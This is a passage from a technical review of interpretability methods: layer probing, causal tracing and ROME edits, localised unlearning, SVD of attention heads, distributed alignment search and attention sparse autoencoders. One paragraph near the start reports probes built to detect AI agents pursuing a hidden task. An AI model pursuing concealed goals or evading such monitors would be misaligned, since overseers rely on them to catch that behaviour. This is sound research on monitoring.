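The average did better in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.052. Some of the variation in which layer is best is noise. For Qwen on HELM, each of five data splits gave a different best layer, so the choice of layer 4 means very little. For Llama on HELM, layer 13 was best in all five splits.

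Learning a separate weight for each layer did no better on average than weighting all layers equally. Guo and colleagues show that the differences between layers mostly repeat information already in the layers' average. With a sixteenth of the training data, the learned weights did worse than equal weights in every combination.

These probes read one attention head per layer instead of the residual stream. Guo and colleagues repeated the averaged version on the residual stream and got similar or slightly better scores, but they did not repeat the single-layer comparison. Averaging may help less on the residual stream, because the stream at each layer already includes what earlier layers added.

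*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) probed six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of each model's depth, to detect AI agents pursuing a hidden task. On Kimi K3, averaging six linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89, while a small transformer that read all six layers and many tokens together scored 0.98. The gain may not come only from reading the layers jointly, because the transformer has 8.1 million weights and the linear probes have 43,014 in total. Averaging small neural networks that read the same single token as the linear probes gave 0.94. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

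Combining layers is sensible for monitoring, where only the final score matters. It is less useful for finding a mechanism, since a good average doesn't show at what depth the information appeared.

### What different depths do

Early probing research on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, described its layers as a pipeline. Parts of speech were easiest to read in the early layers, sentence structure in later ones, and semantic relations later still. This suggested that each layer depends on the previous layer completing its step.

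In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust.

A simplified model that Ferrando and colleagues use helps explain this. It has two layers, each with a single head that multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, W1 or W2, and adds the result:

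```
original order    x + x·W1 + x·W2 + x·W1·W2
layers swapped    x + x·W1 + x·W2 + x·W2·W1
layer 2 deleted   x + x·W1
```

Swapping the layers changes only the last term, in which one layer reads what the other wrote. Real layers are nonlinear, but swapping two neighbours still does little damage if they mostly read from layers further back.

The first layers are an exception. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the first layer was crucial, but deleting any other single layer barely affected the model's predictions. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) compared language models with models for tabular data and found that early layers were crucial in both, although the language models tolerated layer swaps better. These results fit Bair and colleagues' finding that the heads needed for many different tasks are mostly in the first two layers.

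Lad and colleagues propose that a transformer's layers do four overlapping kinds of work. The earliest layers combine nearby tokens into units that have meaning in context. The next group builds up features of the task and of the things the text mentions. From about halfway, the model increasingly converts these features into predictions of the next token. The last layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed.

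This is a rough guide to where to begin a sweep, but a particular property can appear far from where it suggests, as with the toxicity features in Gemma's first layer. A layer that tolerates deletion can also still matter for some tasks. The five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B hardly mattered for general benchmarks, so a test on ordinary text could miss the severe loss of one skill.

### From a readable layer to the weights behind it

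Finding a layer where a probe reads well limits where the information could have come from, because later layers cannot affect an earlier layer's activation at the same or a previous token. If a probe reads Llama 3.1 8B after layer 13, the weights of the 18 later layers, just under half of the model's total, played no part in its score. Those layers may still be essential to the behaviour, because they determine what the model does with the information.

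To narrow down the remaining layers, the researcher can split up the probe's score in the same way as the score of a candidate word:

```
w · h  =  w · embedding  +  sum over heads up to this layer of w · head output
                         +  sum over MLPs up to this layer of w · MLP output
```

The heads whose terms in w · h differ most between true and false statements write the signal directly, but they may only be passing on what an earlier unit detected. For example, a late head could copy the output of Gemma's first-layer toxicity features. Patching earlier units and measuring the change in w · h, rather than in a logit difference, traces the signal further back.

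Repeating the patching while measuring the model's output then shows which of these units also affect behaviour. In Gemma, ablating the features that contributed to both the toxicity score and the next word had a large effect on each, lowering the probe score by 66 and changing the word in 38% of cases. Units that affect both the probe score and the output are better candidates for a search of the weights than all the units in the layer with the highest probe accuracy.

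## Does finding where a behaviour arises show where to change it?

Locating the units behind a behaviour does not necessarily show which weights to edit to change it. Several groups have tested this, mostly on facts that language models have memorised, and found that the best place to edit can be far from the place where the model normally gets the information. A successful edit therefore does not necessarily confirm that the behaviour normally arises in the edited units.

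### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. It takes three kinds of run:

1. **Clean.** Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
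2. **Corrupted.** Add noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. **Restored.** Repeat the corrupted run, but reset the residual stream at one token and one layer to its clean value, and let the model continue from there.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states carry enough information to bring the answer back:

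```
total effect     =  P(Seattle) in clean run     -  P(Seattle) in corrupted run
indirect effect  =  P(Seattle) in restored run  -  P(Seattle) in corrupted run
```

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which was unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from them.

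Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because one layer's output alone has little effect. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early state while freezing the MLPs above it at their corrupted values. The early state lost its effect, so it must have worked through those MLPs. Freezing attention did not have a comparable effect.

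From this they proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its stored properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well.

### The ROME editing method

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering one MLP's second matrix, W. This matrix turns a vector of neuron activations, k, into the MLP's output, k · W. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and the output as the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it does the following:

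1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over a set of short texts, which gives the key k.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that k produces v:

```
new W  =  W  +  (k · C^-1)^T · (v - k · W) / (k · C^-1 · k^T)
```

C is a matrix that records how neuron activations vary together in ordinary text. Including it limits how much the edit disturbs other keys. The change to W has rank one, so ROME moves the model along a single parameter direction inside one matrix.

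Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

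The edit was also tried at different layers and tokens. It generalised best to paraphrases when made at the subject's last token, with a peak at layer 18, close to the layer 15 peak in the tracing results. This seemed to confirm that tracing had found where to edit.

### Does tracing predict which edits work?

That comparison used averages, which could match even if tracing gave no guidance about individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly.

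For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. For the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.5 would have an effect of 0.54. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit in this model, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

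ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They applied these methods to five editing problems:

| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal | Make a false answer more likely |
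| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Subject corrupted with noise | Make the true answer more likely |

Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2%. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a different localisation method that sets activations to zero.

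The positive relationship was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing explained about 3% more of the variance. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noise, because of the five problems, only fact forcing gives the model the same kind of corrupted input as causal tracing. The target answer and the direction of the change can't be the reason, since varying them made little difference in the other four. Even in fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

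Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work in the "wrong" layers because an edit can override information that other layers supply. Suppose several layers together put "Seattle" 6 points ahead of "Paris" in the final scores. An edit that adds 10 points to "Paris" puts it 4 points ahead, whichever layers produced the original lead. Hase and colleagues found this hypothesis surprising because they expected models to depend heavily on layer order. Lad and colleagues later found that models tolerate swaps between neighbouring layers, which makes the hypothesis easier to accept.

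*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reported mixed results for models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, gradients and ablation all pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. In LLaDA, tracing effect and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits succeeded across a broad range of layers. Like Meng and colleagues, Park and Jo compared averages for each layer, so the LLaDA correlation doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying the edits.

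### Editing heads with high probe accuracy

Attention heads pose the same problem. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate linear probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. Their method, ITI, then shifts the outputs of the highest-scoring heads while the model writes:

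```
new head output  =  head output + α · σ · θ
```

θ is a direction associated with true answers, usually the difference between the average activations for true and false ones. σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the rate of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand how the shift worked inside the model, and the improvement alone does not show that the model represents truthfulness in those heads.

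Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that conclusion in Alpaca-7B. They compared the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy, out of 1,024, with 16 random sets of the same size. They multiplied scores for truthfulness and informativeness so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. ITI's edits worked much better on the chosen heads than on the random sets (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

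However, ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the shifts. If a head separates true and false answers poorly, its estimated direction will be noisy, and the edit may fail for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch searched for it by training a rank-one change to the attention output weights:

```
change to layer output  =  (o · a) × (sum over chosen heads of b_h · W_O of head h)
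```

In this formula, o is the outputs of all the layer's heads, joined end to end. Training adjusted the vectors a and b, with b set to zero for every head outside the chosen set. The training data paired true and false answers to the same question, and the objective rewarded the model for increasing its original preference for the true answer by a set margin.

With no restriction on the heads, this training made nearly all answers truthful and informative. Restricting it to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well, but restricting it to random sets of 16 was often just as effective, so the chosen heads' success is not strong evidence for localisation. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly selected heads, one at a time. Five of these heads matched the unrestricted result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

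If the same proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would work equally well, although a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate. The other 19 heads did worse, so location mattered, but probe accuracy was a poor guide to which heads would work well. Each single-head edit wrote to the residual stream through one head's W_O, but its strength, o · a, could depend on every head in the layer, so these edits were also less local than they sound.

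The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. So they may have some special connection to how the model rates answers, even though editing them is no better for controlling what it writes. Wang and Veitch tested only one concept in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to control from many places. But their counterexample shows that a successful edit can't by itself establish where a model represents something.

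### Does location matter for removing knowledge?

Hase and colleagues concluded that finding where activations carry a fact during a normal run is a different problem from finding where an edit can change the answer. Causal tracing addresses the first problem, so it can correctly identify where recall happens and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

*Unlearning* means making a model lose some knowledge while keeping the rest. It might seem to depend more on location, since knowledge left in place could return. Many methods first try to locate the knowledge, then train only the weights at that location.

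In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared three such methods with random selection, using questions about fictitious authors. Each method selected 10% of the rows in the MLPs' second matrices, where each row is the vector one neuron writes to the stream. Random rows gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any method. The margin over the best method was tiny in Llama 3.1 8B (0.529 against 0.525) and larger in OLMo 2 7B (0.582 against 0.542).

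The methods might have found the wrong rows, so Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones. They taught each model most of the facts normally, then taught it the facts to be forgotten by training only a random 10% of the rows. Next they ran unlearning on either those rows or another random 10%. Results for the two sets of rows showed no statistically significant difference across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures (every p-value exceeded 0.3).

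They also tried training the MLPs to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the random rows worked about as well as changing the rows that stored the facts. The experiment did not test attention heads, and it was artificial because ordinary training updates all the weights together.

Results that favour localisation come mostly from tests of whether knowledge stays hidden after an edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to select units that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing these units can block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through other routes. Guo, Syed and colleagues instead edited the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream.

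To find these MLPs for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest, much as Palit and colleagues find the belief point. For CounterFact, where answers are too varied for such probes, they used path patching. They first found the units that write the answer directly to the final scores, then the MLPs with the largest effect through those units. Three comparisons used the sports facts:

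- **Rephrasing.** After learning a new sport for each athlete, the models answered multiple-choice questions. Models edited at the lookup MLPs gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.
- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested the other half. About 20% of the lost accuracy returned after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.
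- **Probing.** After edits guided by causal tracing, probes in early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly. They could read it least well after lookup edits.

These are averages over three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The controls included random units with the same number of weights, so the advantage did not come from making a smaller edit. But the relearning result covers only one task. On CounterFact, none of the edited models relearned much, so the test could not distinguish the locations. Guo and colleagues also agree with part of the criticism, since edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model.

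In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how well unlearning resists relearning in models where they had chosen which weights stored the information. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, updating only those weights. They then measured how well each unlearning method targeted the weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

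When researchers edited the one-billion-parameter model to forget email addresses, the best existing method scored only 0.515 but suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method given the location of the right weights. After the researchers trained the edited models on other personal data and prompted them again, fewer addresses came back from the model whose edit had targeted the right weights. For phone and driving licence numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

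The two methods also used different training objectives, which weakens the result as evidence about location. The storage weights were individual entries scattered at random through most of the model, so the result does not support searching by head or layer either. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such a limited set of weights.

*CLUE* (2025) reports that, on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge, unlearning methods based on localisation preserved other abilities better than general fine-tuning did. This could be because they chose the right weights or because they changed fewer of them. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, WAGLE, one of the methods in that comparison, had no advantage over choosing the same number of rows at random.

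The findings are compatible if many locations can change an answer but fewer can remove the information behind it. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting immediately after unlearning. In the other two experiments, targeting known or well-studied locations showed an advantage mainly after rephrasing or retraining. Running those tests on Lee and colleagues' models would show whether location mattered there too. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly treats localisation evidence as one input to the choice of where to intervene.

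### Which localisation claims can an edit support?

A successful edit shows that a change at that location can control the behaviour. This is a kind of sufficiency, but a weaker one than in a circuit test, where the unit has to produce the behaviour with its original weights. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, in its blog version, calls the weaker claim tautological. Stronger claims need further tests:

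| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A change here can control the behaviour | A successful edit |
| This is a better place to edit than others | Equally well-optimised edits at random locations of the same size do worse |
| The information enters the model here | Tracing points here, and removal withstands rephrasing and relearning better than edits elsewhere |

To show that a unit is necessary or specific, a researcher still has to ablate it. An edit with few side effects does not show that the unit is specific. ROME left most similar subjects unchanged because the direction of its weight change was specific, but the MLP it edited still stores or processes much besides facts about the Space Needle. A failed edit is also weak evidence against a location, because a different edit there may succeed, as happened at random heads when Wang and Veitch replaced ITI's shifts with trained edits.

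Similarly, finding a direction in a head's weights that changes a behaviour does not show that the head's original weights produce that behaviour, because training can create a new mechanism there. A researcher can check for this by running the same search, with the same number of trainable weights, in several randomly chosen heads.

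## How are directions found inside a chosen head or layer?

A single head of GPT-2 small still has 188,416 non-redundant weight directions, and an MLP has millions. Patching the whole unit can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not which part of its input or output matters. Researchers look for that part by splitting a head's weight matrices into simpler pieces, training a direction to control one chosen variable, or learning a set of recurring directions from the activations.

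### Splitting a head into singular directions

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. Applied to a head's QK product, it also splits each match score into separate terms (leaving out the division by a constant):

```
W_QK               =  sum over k of  σ_k · u_k^T · v_k
match score(i, j)  =  sum over k of  (x_i · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_j)
```

Each u_k is a direction in the residual stream at the attending token, and v_k is the matching direction at the token that receives the attention. The term is large only when each token has a large component along its own direction. The singular value σ_k scales the term. The u vectors are mutually orthogonal, and so are the v vectors.

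A head of width 64 has at most 64 terms in its QK product and 64 in its OV product, so the SVD gives up to 128 candidates. The redundant changes of basis leave both products unchanged, so they don't affect the candidates. Each candidate corresponds to a parameter direction inside the head. For example, subtracting u_k^T · u_k · W_Q from W_Q deletes term k of the QK product and leaves the other terms unchanged.

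Here is an example with a two-dimensional stream:

```
W_QK  =  | 6   8 |       σ_1 = 10    u_1 = (1, 0)    v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)
         | 4  -3 |       σ_2 = 5     u_2 = (0, 1)    v_2 = (0.8, -0.6)

x_i = (0.1, 1)           x_j = (1.1, -0.2)

term 1    0.1 × 10 × 0.5  =  0.5
term 2    1.0 ×  5 × 1.0  =  5.0
match score               =  5.5
```

The second term contributes nearly all of the score, even though its singular value is half that of the first. Keeping only the directions with the largest singular values could therefore discard the ones that matter on a particular text.

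### Why singular directions might mean something

The SVD depends only on the weights, so its directions need not match anything the model represents. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when they do. They trained a toy model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that should attend when one feature is present in the first token and another in the second. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the corresponding u and v vectors matched the first and second features respectively. They also proved that this match is exact when the features are spread evenly through the space.

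When the head had 20 pairs of features to detect, all pairs matched singular directions, because training had moved these features to right angles with one another. When it had more features to detect than dimensions, some had to share dimensions, but most singular vectors still matched one feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested indirectly whether singular directions match them. If they do, a few terms should account for most of how much more a head attends to one token than to the others. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough, and the largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions spread over many terms.

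The rotation control is good evidence that the directions themselves matter. But the count of one to four is probably too low, because it includes only enough terms to reach the total preference. If one term contributes 6 and several others together contribute −4, the total is 2 and the count is one, even though the others also affect the total.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a task. They decomposed the QK and OV products of every head and both matrices of every MLP, then trained a mask over the singular directions instead of over edges. In the OV products and MLPs, they replaced whatever the mask removed with activations from a corrupted prompt.

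For IOI, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", keeping 3% gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. The result was less convincing for completing a range of years, where the masked model kept 5% of the directions and gave the same answer as the full model only a third of the time. Several years are correct in that task, so a different answer isn't always wrong, but Ahmad and colleagues did not report accuracy for this task.

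Ahmad and colleagues then looked inside L9H6, one of the name mover heads. One direction separated names from action words such as "went", another responded to names, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. They based these labels on which tokens activate each direction, and acknowledge that their method does not establish each direction's causal role.

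### Tracing the signals that reach a head

Singular directions can also show where a head's input comes from. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used them to trace circuits from a single run of the model, with no patching and no second prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the approach into a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, it works as follows:

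1. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
2. Project each of these outputs onto each of the head's u vectors. Every pair of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, using averaged gradients as in EAP-IG.
4. Remove the signals in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the result.

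The same steps, using the v vectors, find the signals at the other token. The method then repeats this for each earlier head it has found. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, so the method starts with about 7,500 candidates for each token.

The circuits for IOI had an average of 154 edges in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 from an earlier version of the method. In Gemma 2 2B the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single singular direction. The removal test only measures changes in where the head attends, but in a separate check, ablating some of the signals often measurably changed IOI performance too.

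Franco, Rohr and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. They then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is easy to pass, since even a vague description can do so.

The signals that reach a head can change with the wording of the prompt. When the answer is the second of the two names, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover L9H9 attends to it. When the answer comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong name, and L9H9 instead receives more general signals about repeated structure. The combined signals at the last word in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity. A researcher who searched L9H9 using only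 one name order could therefore miss directions it uses for the other.

ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the tokens, so each head keeps one QK matrix. It does not trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, and researchers must choose its threshold by a rule of thumb.

### Training a direction to control a variable

If a mechanism uses a mixture of singular directions, or directions spread over several heads, the SVD of one head will not return it as a single candidate. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains directions for a variable that the researcher chooses in advance, instead of selecting from a fixed list of singular directions.

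The researcher first writes a simple causal model of the task. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues used a model that adds the units, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. To look for the carry variable, DAS runs the language model on "17 + 25 =", which needs a carry, and "30 + 47 =", which does not. If the first run takes its carry value from the second, the causal model predicts 32 instead of 42.

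DAS makes the same exchange in the language model. For a single direction v of length one, the patched activation is:

```
h_patched  =  h_base  +  (h_other · v  -  h_base · v) · v
```

Everything at right angles to v stays unchanged. Gradient descent adjusts v, or several directions at once, to make the model's output match the causal model's prediction as often as possible. The score, interchange accuracy, is the percentage of test pairs where the two outputs agree.

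MIB, the benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods, has a second track for locating variables like this one. It compares DAS with learned masks that select from existing sets of directions: the standard coordinates of the activation, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary, described below). The table gives interchange accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

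| Method | Position of answer, Gemma 2 2B | Answer itself, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | Country of a city, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 95 (100) | 52 (66) | 54 (61) |
| Standard coordinates | 56 (76) | 89 (100) | 52 (64) | 52 (61) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (79) | 47 (61) | 51 (57) |
| Autoencoder features | 48 (57) | 76 (89) | 41 (60) | 51 (55) |
| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 62 (100) | 35 (46) | 48 (53) |

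The first two columns come from multiple-choice questions. Exchanging the whole activation can transfer the answer perfectly at the best layer, but it does much worse at transferring only the answer's position, because it also changes everything else stored in the activation. DAS separates the answer from its position much better. Autoencoder features do no better overall than standard coordinates, which need no training.

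The scores for the carry may be low because DAS missed the variable or because Llama doesn't add by carrying a one. The second explanation is plausible, since Nikankin and colleagues found that a related model does arithmetic with many neurons that each apply a simple rule. A failed search is therefore weak evidence for ruling out the layer if the causal model is in doubt.

Most of these tests used the residual stream, but for IOI the benchmark searched the outputs of known heads in GPT-2 small. It measured the squared error between the causal model's predicted scores and the actual scores. For the position of the repeated name, the error was 1.93 with DAS and 2.26 with each head's whole output, so narrowing the search helped modestly.

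More flexible methods can score higher. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, one team added a nonlinear step to DAS and raised its average accuracy for the country variable in Llama from 58% to 70% on a private test set. But a flexible enough method can appear to find variables that the model doesn't contain, much as a flexible activation probe can memorise its training data.

### How patching one direction can mislead

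A direction can pass the DAS test even if the model does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a toy network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by the output weights (0, 2, 1) and adds the results. Only the third number carries x to the output, so the first two can stand for a layer that plays no part in the task.

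The first number varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is *disconnected*. The second could change the output, but it is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Suppose x is 5 in run A and 1 in run B, and the researcher copies from A to B along a direction that mixes the two:

```
run A   h = (5, 0)        run B   h = (1, 0)        v = (1, 1) / √2

h_A · v - h_B · v   =  (5 - 1) / √2        =  2.83
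patched h           =  (1, 0) + 2.83 · v   =  (3, 2)

contribution to the output, with weights (0, 2)
  run B unchanged           0 × 1 + 2 × 0  =  0
  both numbers from A       0 × 5 + 2 × 0  =  0
  only v from A             0 × 3 + 2 × 2  =  4
```

Copying the disconnected number, the dormant number, or both has no effect on the output. Copying only their mixture adds 4, because variation in the disconnected number switches on the dormant one. The third number still contributes 1, so the network outputs 5, as if x had been 5.

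Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small, which has little role in the IOI circuit. They used DAS to train two directions to control the order of the two names, one in the MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream after that layer. A loss above 100% in the table means the model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one on average.

| What the patch exchanged | Logit difference lost | Answers changed |
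|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Exchanging all the neurons slightly helped the model, but exchanging just one direction among them removed nearly half of its preference for the right name. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. They consider the residual stream direction genuine because further experiments confirmed its role in the circuit.

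MLPs are especially prone to this problem. The second matrix in this MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. A single head's W_O expands 64 numbers to 768, so every direction in its input can affect its output. This form of the problem is therefore less likely inside one head, although some of the head's output may still have no effect on later layers.

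Makelov and colleagues also show that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to making a rank-one weight edit. An edit like ROME's can therefore activate a dormant pathway in an MLP that does not store the fact. This may explain why edits succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little effect, as Hase and colleagues observed.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a real representation often has a disconnected part, because inputs can produce activations with components along directions that later weights ignore.

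To show this, they took the third number in the toy network, which does carry x, and patched only the part of its direction that can affect the output. The result was 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test too. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and they did not rescale the shortened vector. Rescaling it gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when shortened and rescaled in the same way, so the comparison does not distinguish the two directions in this network.

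Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels "correct" and "misleading" are artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden activations can make the misleading direction play the role of the correct one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the GPT-2 results.

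The two groups disagree about how to interpret those results. Wu and colleagues reproduced the low rate of changed answers for the MLP and consider 4% a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference in their original paper, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component may matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. For a typical IOI prompt, losing 46.7% of the logit difference would cut the odds in favour of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' example.

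Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order in each layer-8 head separately, and every head scored 0%. L8H6 and L8H10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, scored less than 20% together, while the layer's whole attention output reached about 48%. This is evidence that several heads share the signal. A head that scored 0% could still supply part of it, because the score counts only changed answers.

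Wu and colleagues still regard DAS as sound if researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones. They object that Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS either, but they hold that a successful exchange must be backed by further evidence that the model normally uses the direction. The MLP result supports this view, since measuring the logit difference for one direction would have suggested a role that patching the whole layer did not confirm.

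### Learning a dictionary of attention outputs

DAS requires a hypothesis about what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and reconstructs each of a model's activations from only a few of them. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on z, the concatenated outputs of all the heads in an attention layer before multiplication by W_O. In GPT-2 small, z has 768 numbers, 64 from each of 12 heads.

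```
f_i  =  max(0, w_i · z + c_i)                      how active feature i is
z    ≈  f_1 · d_1 + f_2 · d_2 + ... + b            the rebuilt activation
```

Training adjusts the vectors w_i and d_i and the constants to bring the rebuilt activation close to the real one, while a penalty keeps most features at zero. z includes every head, so a single feature can span several heads.

To attribute a feature to heads, Kissane and colleagues cut d_i into 12 slices of 64 numbers. A head's share is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the slices' lengths. If the slice for head 3 has length 0.8, the slice for head 7 has length 0.6 and the rest are zero, the shares are 57% and 43%. These shares are the same for every text, so to find which heads activated the feature on a particular text, they split w_i · z into one term per head. With the attention weights fixed, they can split each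 term further by the token the head read from.

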